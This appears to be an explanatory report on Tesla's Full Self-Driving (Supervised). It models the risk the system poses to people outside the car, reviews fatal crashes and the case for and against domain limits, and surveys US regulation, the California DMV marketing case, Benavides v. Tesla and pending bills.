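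### What independent studies have found

IIHS considers partial automation a convenience rather than a safety feature. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars. The studies found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that emergency braking and similar features already prevented. However, the Nissan and BMW systems do much less of the driving than FSD, so the results may not apply to it.

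According to Koopman, GM reports no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise. This much better record does not show that Super Cruise is safer than FSD, because GM counts only crashes that were its system's fault and restricts the system to approved roads.

Waymo makes a more careful comparison, published in peer-reviewed journals, between its driverless taxis and human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the types of road they use. By its count, its taxis have 79% fewer airbag crashes than those drivers. Waymo can make a cleaner comparison than Tesla because its cars have no driver who might take over just before a crash.

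Insurance claims provide a separate check, because they do not depend on a damaged car sending data to its maker. Koopman describes Tesla's record for injury and medical claims as "lackluster". This is weak evidence against FSD, since claims for a whole model mostly reflect manual driving. In Tesla's North American data for 2025, FSD on HW4 cars accounted for about 7% of the miles. Even if it halved claims per mile, total claims would fall by about 3.5%, and other differences between models and their owners could easily hide a change that small. To measure FSD's effect, an insurer would need to know whether FSD was on before each crash and how far each customer had driven with it. Tesla sells car insurance in several US states, so it has both the claims and the driving records for such a study.

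## Whether wide operation raises the risk to other road users

FSD (Supervised) makes a road less safe for people outside the car if the system's mistakes that drivers fail to catch hurt more of them than the system prevents from being hurt. Nobody has published the figures needed to work this out for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. A simple model can still show which figures matter most and why a domain limit could either protect or harm other road users.

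### A model of the risk

An error by the system hurts someone only if the driver does not correct it in time and the car then hits something. The harm per mile from system errors is therefore

harm from errors = e × m × h

where e is the number of dangerous errors per mile, m is the chance that the driver misses one, and h is the chance that a missed error hurts someone.

The system's error rate, the chance that the driver misses an error, and the resulting harm all depend on the road and the conditions. A car that drifts out of its lane could kill a cyclist beside it, but might hurt nobody on an empty motorway. Low sun raises both the error rate and the chance of a miss, so multiplying their averages would understate the danger.

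Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance similarly separate the events that lead to a hazard from those that follow it, such as a collision. They include speed in both groups because it affects whether the car detects an obstacle and how well it can brake.

People also crash for reasons unrelated to the system, and the system prevents some of those crashes. If drivers without it would hurt people at a rate of b per mile, and it prevents harm at a rate of p, then

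total harm per mile = b + (e × m × h) − p

The system makes a road more dangerous when e × m × h is greater than p. To judge the effect on other road users, both sides of this comparison should include only harm to people outside the car, because a driver may accept some extra risk for a more relaxing trip, but a pedestrian gains nothing from the driver's comfort.

Crash figures from supervised driving give only the total. Attentive drivers keep m small, so a low crash rate can hide a large e.

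### If drivers relax as the software improves

Suppose the system makes one dangerous error every 2,000 miles and a new version makes one every 50,000. That is a 25-fold improvement, the same factor Tesla claims for version 15. The error rates and the drivers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Software and driver | Miles per dangerous error | Share of errors the driver misses | Miles per missed error |
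|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 million |
| New version, equally careful driver | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 million |
| New version, driver 5 times likelier to miss | 50,000 | 1 in 200 | 10 million |
| New version, driver 25 times likelier to miss | 50,000 | 1 in 40 | 2 million |

The gain disappears in the last row. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have seen six dangerous errors a year with the old version, but about one every four years with the new one. With errors that rare, the driver has little reason to expect one and little practice at correcting it.

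A 25-fold change is much larger than the rise in disengagement that IIHS measured over a month, though nobody has tracked drivers over several years. The possible increase is also limited, because a driver who already misses one error in ten can become at most ten times more likely to miss one. Even if that driver stopped watching altogether, the new version would produce one missed error every 50,000 miles, compared with one every 20,000 before. Relaxing can raise the miss rate most among drivers who supervised well at first. Better software will probably still reduce the number of missed errors, but by less than the fall in the error rate suggests.

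### Easy miles and hard miles

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of miles are easy, with one dangerous error every 100,000 miles, and 10% are hard, with one every 1,000. In 10 million miles, the system makes 90 errors on easy roads and 1,000 on hard ones, so about 92% of the errors happen on the hard tenth of the miles. The overall rate is about one error every 9,200 miles, which is far from the rate on either kind of road.

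A domain limit that blocked the system on hard roads would remove those 1,000 errors. But people would still have to make the journeys, so they would drive the million hard miles without the system. Suppose that they would hurt three people over those miles, and that one in ten of the system's errors that drivers miss hurts someone. The table shows how many people would be hurt on the same roads with the system on.

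| | System prevents 20% of the harm drivers would do alone | System prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Driver misses 1 error in 100 | 3.4 people hurt | 2.5 people hurt |
| Driver misses 1 error in 50 | 4.4 people hurt | 3.5 people hurt |

The limit would reduce harm wherever the figure is above three. If the system prevents half of the harm drivers would otherwise do and they miss one in 100 of its errors, the limit increases harm, even though it removes nearly all of the system's errors. If they miss two in 100, the limit reduces harm. The 92% is therefore a reason to look closely at hard roads, but it is not enough to decide whether the system should be available there.

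### Who has been hurt

In at least three crashes that killed someone outside the Tesla, there is good evidence that FSD was on.

| Crash | Person killed | Evidence that FSD was on | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 17, Arizona, November 2023 | Pedestrian, 71 | Tesla's report to NHTSA | Car hit her in low sun |
| Near Seattle, April 2024 | Motorcyclist, 28 | Car's event-data recorder | Car hit the motorcycle from behind while the driver looked at a phone |
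| Katy, Texas, June 2026 | Woman in her home, 76 | Electronic data from the car | Driver overrode the system with the accelerator |

The Seattle case fits the model most closely. The driver told a state trooper that he was using Autopilot, but *Tesla that killed a motorcyclist near Seattle* (Krisher, 2024) reports that the Washington State Patrol downloaded the recorder's data and established that the car was using FSD. The system did not keep the car from hitting the motorcycle, and the driver was not watching. The motorcycle gave its rider no protection, whereas the same error behind a large car might have damaged only the vehicles.

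The Katy crash provides much less evidence about the software's driving, and the NTSB has not determined its cause. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports that the driver was arrested on 1 July for manslaughter.

In two crashes from October 2026, the only evidence that FSD was on is the driver's statement. Barmann (2026) reports in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* that a Tesla hit a 71-year-old man at about 2:35 a.m. as he tried to cross a California motorway on foot. At least one other vehicle then hit him. Dashcam video shows the Tesla braking and steering left to avoid him. Police said it was travelling at 70 mph on impact, so the braking had probably only just begun. They did not say whether the driver or the software braked. An unaided driver might well have hit him too, since a car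 at that speed needs about 117 metres to stop and few people expect a pedestrian on a motorway.

The other driver, a 22-year-old, told the authorities he had fallen asleep with the car in self-driving mode before it hit a police patrol car, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. Viviani's *Tesla driver claims he was asleep on self-driving before hitting CHP cruiser* (2026) reports that the crash injured two people. If the driver's account is right, he had stopped supervising entirely, and m was close to 1. But a driver's word is weak evidence of which system was on. The driver who killed the motorcyclist near Seattle named the wrong system, and a driver facing charges may have a reason to blame the car.

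A larger group of crashes involves either Autopilot or FSD, but Tesla's redactions conceal which. By mid-October 2026, Lambert had matched nine fatal crashes in Tesla's federal reports to local news. Three of them killed people outside the Tesla, including Stephen Field, whose car was hit by a Tesla that ran a stop sign in New Jersey, and Leonidas Davis, 55, a motorcyclist who died at a junction in Moraine, Ohio. News outlets had described the vehicle that hit Davis only as a sedan. Electrek identified it as a Model X by comparing the time in Tesla's report with the time police gave, which differed by about six minutes.

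The third was Phillip Eastman, 68. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that a Model Y crossed the grass median of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, in August 2026, hit a tree and then struck his SUV head-on. Either Autopilot or FSD could have been on, because both can be used on that kind of road.

We can't conclude from these nine crashes that a third of the people killed are outside the car, because Lambert could match only crashes that the press had covered and that the unredacted details made identifiable. The crashes in NHTSA's special investigations killed about two dozen people, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*, but that count isn't much help either because it also combines the systems.

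Mukherjee and colleagues cite US figures in which vulnerable road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, made up about 20% of traffic deaths in 2021, or just over 8,500 people. If their share of deaths involving FSD were much higher than their share of deaths involving similar Teslas driven manually on the same roads, the system might be protecting its occupants better than the people around them.

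### The case for a limit

The main argument for a limit is that drivers learn to trust the system on easy roads and then keep trusting it on hard ones. At the invented error rates above, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would see a dangerous error about once in nine years on easy roads, but about once a year on hard roads. In nearly all of that driver's experience, the car makes no serious mistakes, so the driver has little reason to expect a risk a hundred times higher at an unfamiliar junction.

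Unusual road layouts add to the danger because the network has had little training on them. A local owner might know that the car handles a particular layout badly and take over beforehand, but a visitor finds out only when the car makes a mistake.

Interviews with users suggest that many cannot be relied on to set their own limits. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta. Some knowingly broke the rules for using the system. Others used it in unsafe situations because they were inexperienced or did not understand what it could handle. Better instructions might help the inexperienced users, but a limit built into the car would protect other people from both groups. This is why the NTSB asked carmakers to build in such limits.

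A strict domain limit would not protect anyone from a driver who falls asleep on an approved road. If the limit confined the system to motorways, where errors are rarer, drivers might even become less attentive there.

### People who never agreed to the risk

A person who buys FSD chooses to use it, though perhaps without understanding it well. Mukherjee and colleagues cite researchers who see a crisis of informed consent among these drivers. No one has asked other road users for their consent. Senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote in a letter published by Markey's office that families "deserve to know whether the technology operating their neighbor's vehicle is safe".

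One objection to requiring bystanders' consent is that pedestrians already share the road with learners, tired commuters and people in a hurry without being asked. If every new risk to bystanders required their consent, manufacturers could not introduce a new brake or headlight.

But society does control those risks collectively. Learners have to pass a test set by a public authority, and speed limits apply to everyone. The equivalent for FSD would be public evidence that people outside the car are no worse off when drivers use it. That standard does not require a perfect system, or even a domain limit if the system meets it on every type of road. It puts the burden of proof on Tesla, which holds the data and earns money from selling FSD.

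The question is harder if the system reduces injuries overall but shifts some of them to other people. Suppose it prevented ten injuries to people in cars and caused two among pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by eight, but pedestrians would be worse off, while drivers would gain both safety and convenience. Someone who cares only about the total would keep the system on, but someone who thinks it unfair to endanger one group for another's benefit would want to block it where there are many pedestrians, or improve how it responds to them. Nobody has shown that FSD shifts injuries in this way, but a single crash rate for all road users could not reveal such a shift.

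### What a limit would cost

People crash more often per mile in towns than on motorways, so a system that prevents crashes could do the most good in towns. Tesla's 2025 collision rates for North America allow a rough estimate. On motorways, FSD users had about 0.1 fewer major collisions per million miles than people driving Teslas manually. On busier town streets, they had about 0.38 fewer. If FSD caused the whole difference on every type of road, about 69% of the major collisions it prevented would have been on the 37% of its miles driven off motorways, and restricting it to motorways would give up that benefit.

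This is the best argument against a broad limit, but it depends on figures with the biases already described. The result also changes with the software. At the 2024 collision rates, the same limit would have had a much smaller downside.

Drivers would also keep some protection when a limit switched FSD off, because automatic emergency braking would still work. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which such braking reduced rear-end crashes by about half. A fair estimate of the safety lost under a limit should count only the protection FSD adds beyond automatic braking.

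Handovers could also create dangers. A limit that forced a handover every 50 miles would cause 200,000 handovers in 10 million miles. In the example above, with a driver who misses one error in 100, the limit would prevent ten missed errors over that distance. If one handover in 20,000 went as badly as a missed error, that would cancel the benefit. Confusion over who is steering contributed to many of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

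Still, a handover at a fixed boundary is much easier than an emergency takeover. The car can warn the driver a mile ahead, and the driver can take the wheel on a straight road. GM and Ford already do this at the edges of their approved networks. Limits that depend on the weather are more worrying, because conditions can change quickly and the driver may have to take over when it is hardest to see.

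A limit might also slow Tesla's learning, since the company would receive fewer recordings of the system's mistakes on difficult roads. Tesla could still run the network in shadow mode on those roads, but it would lose examples of how the network's own small errors build up. Simulation and paid test drivers could supply some of these examples, at greater cost to Tesla and with less risk to the public.

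Tesla's remaining argument is that drivers can judge a situation better than a fixed rule. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of Max Paul Franklin, who had a heart attack and used FSD to travel 13 miles from his driveway to a hospital emergency room. A system confined to motorways could not have driven the whole route, so FSD's wide domain may have saved his life. But a person having a heart attack is a poor supervisor, so the trip also put other people at risk. Such emergencies are also too rare to be the basis of policy for all other trips.

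### Partial limits

A carmaker has options between allowing the system everywhere and confining it to motorways. It could restrict use in bad weather or on certain roads, lower the car's speed, or check the driver more strictly where errors are more likely.

Low sun may be the easiest visibility problem to anticipate. The car can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and location, and compare it with the direction of the road. Tesla's software could then predict glare even when it fails to detect it in the camera image. This would have been possible on Interstate 17, where the sun was low and ahead of the car. Clouds, hills and trees would cause false alarms by blocking the sun, so slowing down and warning the driver would be a better response to the prediction than switching the system off.

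The safest response to fog or dust depends on whether the system is already driving. Preventing it from starting in thick fog requires no handover. If the car enters fog at 70 mph with the system on, switching off at once could be more dangerous than slowing down smoothly while the driver takes over.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance offer an alternative to an on-off threshold. Their method combines measured conditions with uncertainty about the neural network and its data to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly at that moment, and how uncertain that estimate is. A car could slow down as the estimated likelihood fell. They demonstrated the method on a parking system, where stopping is easy, so Tesla or a regulator would have to test it thoroughly before using it at motorway speeds.

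Limits by road type would address the errors at junctions that make up most of the reports in NHTSA's red-light investigation. They would not have kept FSD off Interstate 17, where Story died, or applied in Vallejo. Blocking only known trouble spots would keep most of the benefit in towns, but it would not help at a dangerous junction that nobody has identified.

Lower speeds would help almost everywhere. If a pedestrian steps out 33 metres ahead and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking hard, a car travelling at 30 mph stops just in time, while one travelling at 40 mph hits the pedestrian at about 34 mph. In the model, a lower speed reduces m by giving the driver more time to correct an error, and h by making a collision milder or preventing it. Mukherjee and colleagues list lower vehicle speeds among the measures that have reduced injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.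 Tesla has used a speed cap before, when it removed radar from Autopilot cars. But a car travelling well below the speed of traffic can provoke risky overtaking, so a cap suits towns and bad weather better than a clear motorway.

Stricter monitoring would still let the driver use the system everywhere. In the example, halving the share of errors that drivers miss on hard roads would remove about 46% of all missed errors, compared with only 4% for the same improvement on easy roads. The car could allow a shorter glance away near a junction than on an open motorway, much as Tesla added extra checks for Autopilot away from motorways in 2023. Stricter monitoring would not help when the car swerves into an oncoming lane without warning, and drivers may learn to satisfy the checks without paying attention to the road.

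Of these measures, lower speeds in poor visibility and stricter monitoring near junctions seem the easiest to justify now. They target situations in which FSD is known to have failed, and they would forgo little benefit if the system turns out to be safer than human drivers in towns. A general ban on using FSD in towns would need better evidence than anyone has published.

### The data that would decide it

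Tesla would have to count dangerous errors separately for each type of road, weather condition and software version, including the errors that drivers corrected. Counting takeovers is not enough, because drivers also take over when nothing is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues cite interviews by Chu and colleagues with 26 safety drivers, who often braked or steered early to compensate for faults in their cars. An early takeover can prevent a crash, but it leaves unknown what the software would have done next. Tesla could estimate this by replaying the scene in simulation without the driver's intervention.

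To find out how many errors drivers miss, investigators would need the same records matched with the cabin camera's data on where the driver was looking. The matched data would show whether m rises as the software improves, and whether it is higher on roads new to the driver.

Measuring the risk to people outside the car would require linking Tesla's collision counts to police and hospital records, and counting pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and occupants of other vehicles separately. Near misses also matter, but crash data omit them. The senators' letter cites former Tesla employees who labelled driving videos and described cars that nearly hit children. The senators want NHTSA to require reports of near misses involving pedestrians, cyclists and school buses.

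A randomised trial could test a domain limit directly. Tesla could recruit volunteers who already use FSD, restrict it to motorways in a random half of their cars for a year, and count every crash in both groups, whether the system was on or off. The difference between the groups would reflect the benefits lost in towns, the errors avoided and any problems with handovers.

Such a trial would not need to be very large to detect a difference as big as the one in Tesla's figures. Suppose each volunteer normally drives 12,000 miles a year with FSD, including 5,000 away from motorways. If Tesla's 2025 rates reflect the system's true effect, 16,000 cars with the limit would have about 69 major collisions in a year, and 16,000 without it would have about 40. A trial of that size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists are much rarer,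 so measuring the effect on them would take far more cars or several years, and Tesla would probably replace the software before the trial ended.

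## How United States regulators, lawmakers and courts have responded

Tesla did not have to show US authorities that FSD (Supervised) was safe before selling it. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes later if it finds a safety defect. NHTSA, Congress and the courts have not so far required Tesla to limit where private owners can use the system.

### Sell first, investigate later

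The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards set minimum requirements for equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. Manufacturers certify that their new cars meet all applicable standards, and can then sell them without NHTSA testing them first. No standard specifies how well a Level 2 system must recognise a traffic light, or which roads drivers may use it on. Tesla can therefore send customers a new version of FSD without NHTSA's prior approval.

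The same approach applies to Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, after certifying them itself. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, when the cars were already carrying passengers (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency is examining the data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable to a car without pedals or mirrors.

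This arrangement lets carmakers introduce useful technology quickly and spares NHTSA from judging every software release. But where no standard exists, the first clear evidence of a problem may come from crashes.

### From a complaint to a recall

NHTSA looks for signs of vehicle defects in owners' complaints, companies' crash reports and news stories. Members of the public can also petition it to investigate, as someone did over Robotaxis in school zones. If the agency sees a possible pattern, it opens an investigation.

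| Stage | What NHTSA does | Where the FSD investigations stand |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | Collects reports and questions the maker | Red lights and wrong lanes, since October 2025 |
| Engineering analysis | Studies the suspected defect in more depth, often with its own tests | Fog, glare and dust, since March 2026 |
| Recall request | Asks the maker to recall the cars | No public request |
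| Formal decision | Publishes its evidence, hears the maker and the public, and can order a recall | Not reached |

NHTSA can close an investigation at either of the first two stages. According to Sina (新浪网), a preliminary evaluation can also lead directly to a recall. Manufacturers nearly always agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one, as Tesla did in 2023 when it recalled FSD Beta despite disputing the agency's analysis. If a manufacturer refuses an order, NHTSA has to prove the defect in court.

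The agency can fine a company that does not answer its questions. According to 新浪网, the maximum fine is $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a total of about $139 million. Fines for a single unanswered request would take more than 13 years to reach that total.

Michael Brooks (2026) of the Center for Auto Safety told a House subcommittee in January that NHTSA's defect powers were "oftentimes incredibly slow and ineffective". The fog and glare investigation supports his point about slowness. NHTSA opened it in October 2024, and Tesla has since released versions 13, 14 and 15 of Full Self-Driving.

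### What makes a risk unreasonable

Federal law defines vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when one happens. It doesn't set a number of crashes at which a risk becomes unreasonable. NHTSA has to consider how often something fails and how badly people could get hurt, so it needs fewer failures to find an unreasonable risk in the steering than in the air conditioning.

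A federal appeals court considered a similar problem in 1975, in a case about General Motors pickup trucks whose wheels could break when owners overloaded them, for example with heavy camper bodies. The court held that a significant number of failures can establish a defect, and that failures caused by misuse count if the maker could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. NHTSA applied this idea to automation in 2016 guidance. It warned that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if its design does not allow for foreseeable situations in which a distracted driver has to take over.

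### A recall without a trip to the garage

Under US law, a carmaker that recalls a car must notify NHTSA and the owners, and remedy the defect free of charge. It can repair the car, replace it or refund the price, and a software update counts as a repair. Tesla can therefore fix a defect under recall by sending an update over the internet while the car is parked at home.

Calling a software update a recall has practical consequences, though drivers sometimes object to the term because nobody takes the car anywhere. A recall creates a public record of the defect, the number of cars that have it and the number that have received the remedy. NHTSA can reopen the matter if the remedy looks inadequate, as it did after the 2023 Autopilot recall. An ordinary update, such as Tesla's unexplained fix for the junction in Joppa, need not leave such a record.

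Tesla could impose a domain limit on the whole fleet in the same way, with an update that blocks FSD on certain roads or above a certain speed in fog. NHTSA would find it much harder to establish that the law requires such a limit.

### Why a missing limit is hard to call a defect

NHTSA accepts that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for driving it, so Tesla can argue that someone who leaves FSD on in thick fog has made a bad decision with a working product. Carmakers also sell cars that can go twice the speed limit, and NHTSA does not treat the lack of a speed limiter as a defect.

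FSD's wide domain creates a second difficulty for NHTSA. The agency could treat the use of Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic as foreseeable misuse, but Tesla designed FSD for those roads. NHTSA would have to show that FSD performs too badly there, and Tesla could then offer to improve the software instead of restricting it.

The manufacturer also proposes the remedy in a recall. In the 2023 Autopilot recall, Tesla chose stronger warnings, and drivers could still use the system on the same roads. NHTSA can reject an inadequate remedy, but it would need evidence that nothing short of a limit on where the system operates would work.

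The red-light investigation could supply some of that evidence, because it examines whether the system's sudden actions leave the driver time to supervise. If Tesla's records show that even attentive drivers could not prevent violations at certain kinds of junction, holding the driver legally responsible would be a poor solution. An obvious remedy would be to block the system at those junctions, at least until Tesla showed that it had fixed the fault.

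NHTSA could avoid the defect process by writing a safety standard for domain limits, much as the NTSB has urged since 2017. But the law requires standards to be practicable and objective. NHTSA could easily write a test for whether a car refuses to start the system on the wrong type of road, but a test for whether the maker has chosen the right roads for a neural network would be much harder to write.

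### What the states control

The federal government regulates how vehicles perform, while states mainly regulate drivers, roads and sales. Brooks lists traffic law, car dealers, insurance, registration, licensing, crash investigation, inspections and consumer protection among the states' traditional powers. State courts also hear claims for negligence and defective products.

A state can fine an FSD driver for texting or running a red light, even if the software drove through the light. It can also require a permit for driverless testing, but such rules generally start at Level 3 and do not cover FSD (Supervised).

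A state's power to require a domain limit is less certain. Federal law stops states from setting their own standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard already covers. No federal standard covers the domains of Level 2 systems, so a state might argue that it can set its own limit. A carmaker would probably challenge such a rule in court and argue that it could not build a different car for each state. States have clearer authority over traffic law. They could forbid drivers to use these systems in work zones, for example, though police would find it hard to tell from outside the car whether the driver or the system was steering.

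### California's case over two names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used its licensing power to challenge Tesla's advertising. The case concerned what Tesla called its systems and did not test how they drove.

The California DMV alleged that, from May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The DMV objected that the cars could not drive themselves then and still cannot. In November 2023, it filed accusations against the licences Tesla needs to make and sell cars in the state.

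Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla also objected that nobody had shown harm to a customer. 新浪网 reports that the administrative law judge rejected the second objection because the DMV can act against misleading advertising without waiting for someone to be harmed.

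After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge found both names misleading and unlawful. The judge considered "Full Self-Driving" plainly contrary to fact, and "Autopilot" more ambiguous but still part of a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so it kept both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).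 The DMV did not withdraw its finding that Tesla had broken the law.

The ruling may make drivers slightly more cautious about where they use the system, since a driver who believes the old name has less reason to switch it off. But the product is now called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which keeps the original phrase, and it works on the same roads as before.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on the lack of a domain limit concerns Autopilot, not FSD. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

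Angulo and Benavides's family argued that the Model S was defective because it lacked three things:

- *geofencing*, a domain limit based on location, which would have blocked Autopilot on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

Tesla blamed McGee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, filed *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) with three other groups in support of Tesla. They argue that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that everyone knew an Autopilot driver had to watch the road. They also argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

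In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla has to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). It had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026).

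The award does not divide the blame among the three omissions, so it does not show how much the missing geofence mattered to the jurors. A geofence would have kept Autopilot off, but McGee might still have reached for his phone. The plaintiffs' case makes most sense if he reached for it because he trusted the car to drive itself.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) case page listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

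Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, including when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Under the second, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under both tests, courts judge the design by the technical knowledge available when the maker built the car.

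The Chamber and its allies argue that geofencing was not customary in 2019, so buyers would not have expected it. They also warn that companies may stop offering helpful features if each one creates a duty to add several more. This objection is fairly convincing when applied to braking for hazards outside the lane, which they say could make a car stop for hazards that don't exist and cause a rear-end crash.

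The objection is weaker for geofencing. GM had limited Super Cruise to mapped motorways since 2017, and the NTSB had asked Tesla for a domain limit that year. A design can be a reasonable alternative before it becomes customary. GM's example also suggests that a duty to add a limit need not force driver assistance off the market.

The punitive damages may be easier for Tesla to reduce. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the judgment or, failing that, to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, so the cap would cut the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argues in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible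 enough to deserve punishment.

A Florida Senate bill to limit carmakers' liability for driver assistance died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

Even if Tesla loses the appeal, the geofencing argument will not easily apply to FSD, because a plaintiff would have to argue that Tesla designed the system for too many roads.

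### Cases about FSD itself

No jury appears to have decided whether FSD was to blame for a death. The clearest opportunity for such a verdict was the lawsuit over Johna Story's death in low sun on Interstate 17. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) calls hers the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Tesla settled the case without a public ruling on whether drivers should have been able to use the system in such glare.

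Tesla settled a prominent Autopilot case in September 2026, shortly before a jury trial. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that a Model S hit a fire engine on a California motorway in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. Tesla intended Autopilot for motorways, so the case would have had little bearing on domain limits. However, the judge had allowed the family to pursue a claim that Tesla and Musk misrepresented what the system could do.

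The family of Martha Avila, who died in the Katy crash, has sued Tesla and the driver, alleging a defective driver-assistance design (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). They sued before the NTSB published the accelerator data. Tesla can use those data much as it used McGee's pressing of the accelerator in the Benavides case, where jurors still assigned Tesla a third of the blame.

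In a separate class action in California, a federal court has allowed people who bought FSD between October 2016 and August 2024 to sue Tesla as a group, according to 新浪网. They say Tesla charged them for self-driving that it never delivered. One of them paid $8,000 in 2017. The court has not yet decided whether they are right.

### Two bills with opposite gaps

Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the *Stay in Your Lane Act* in the U.S. Senate on 17 December 2025. The bill would require the maker of any system at Level 2 or above to define the system's domain, declare it to NHTSA, publish the same declaration online and ensure that the system does not operate outside that domain.

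The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a broader House bill from Ohio Republican Bob Latta, would require a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. The system would also have to recognise the limits of its domain and respond when it reaches them.

| | Stay in Your Lane Act | SELF DRIVE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers FSD (Supervised) | Yes | No, only Levels 3 to 5 |
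| Who defines the domain | The maker | The maker |
| What the public can see | The maker's declaration | No requirement to publish the safety case |
| Standard of safety | No more than "inconsequential risk" | No "unreasonable risk" |
| Last known step | In a Senate committee | Passed a House subcommittee, 12 votes to 11 |

Markey's office argues that most Level 2 systems already stay on roads their engineers have mapped, and that the bill would require what companies now do voluntarily. The office named Super Cruise and BlueCruise as examples, according to Briefly's *Tesla would have to rein in FSD under new Democratic bill*. BlueCruise fits that description only partly, because drivers can use it on most roads if they keep a hand on the wheel.

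Tesla could try to comply by declaring nearly every road in the country as its domain. The definition of "safely" makes this harder, because Tesla would be claiming that it had designed FSD to pose no more than an inconsequential risk on all of them. If that standard is taken literally, though, hardly any system could meet it in city traffic, where even good drivers pose more risk than that. The bill also has no provision for NHTSA to test or approve a declaration. Publication of the declaration might still be the bill's most useful effect, since Tesla now redacts from its crash reports whether the car was within its domain.

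Critics of a compulsory limit can use the arguments that Tesla's allies made in the Benavides appeal, or point to the crashes FSD might prevent on roads where the limit would bar it. Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act make a related case for fewer restrictions. Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee, said that automated cars could save lives by reducing human error, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported. An industry group that represents Waymo also supports the bill, which would override state laws on automated vehicles, while unions oppose it.

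Brooks objected that an earlier draft would write a "Level 2 Loophole" into federal law. He noted that Level 2 cars have been involved in far more deaths than cars at all higher levels combined. There are also far more Level 2 cars, so the death count does not show that they are more dangerous per mile. But because there are so many, the bill would leave out most of the automated driving now on American roads. It would require a company to show that its driverless car can recognise the edge of its domain, but would not require this for closely related software that the company sells to private owners. Latta's side could reply that a driverless car needs stricter rules because nobody in it is watching the road.

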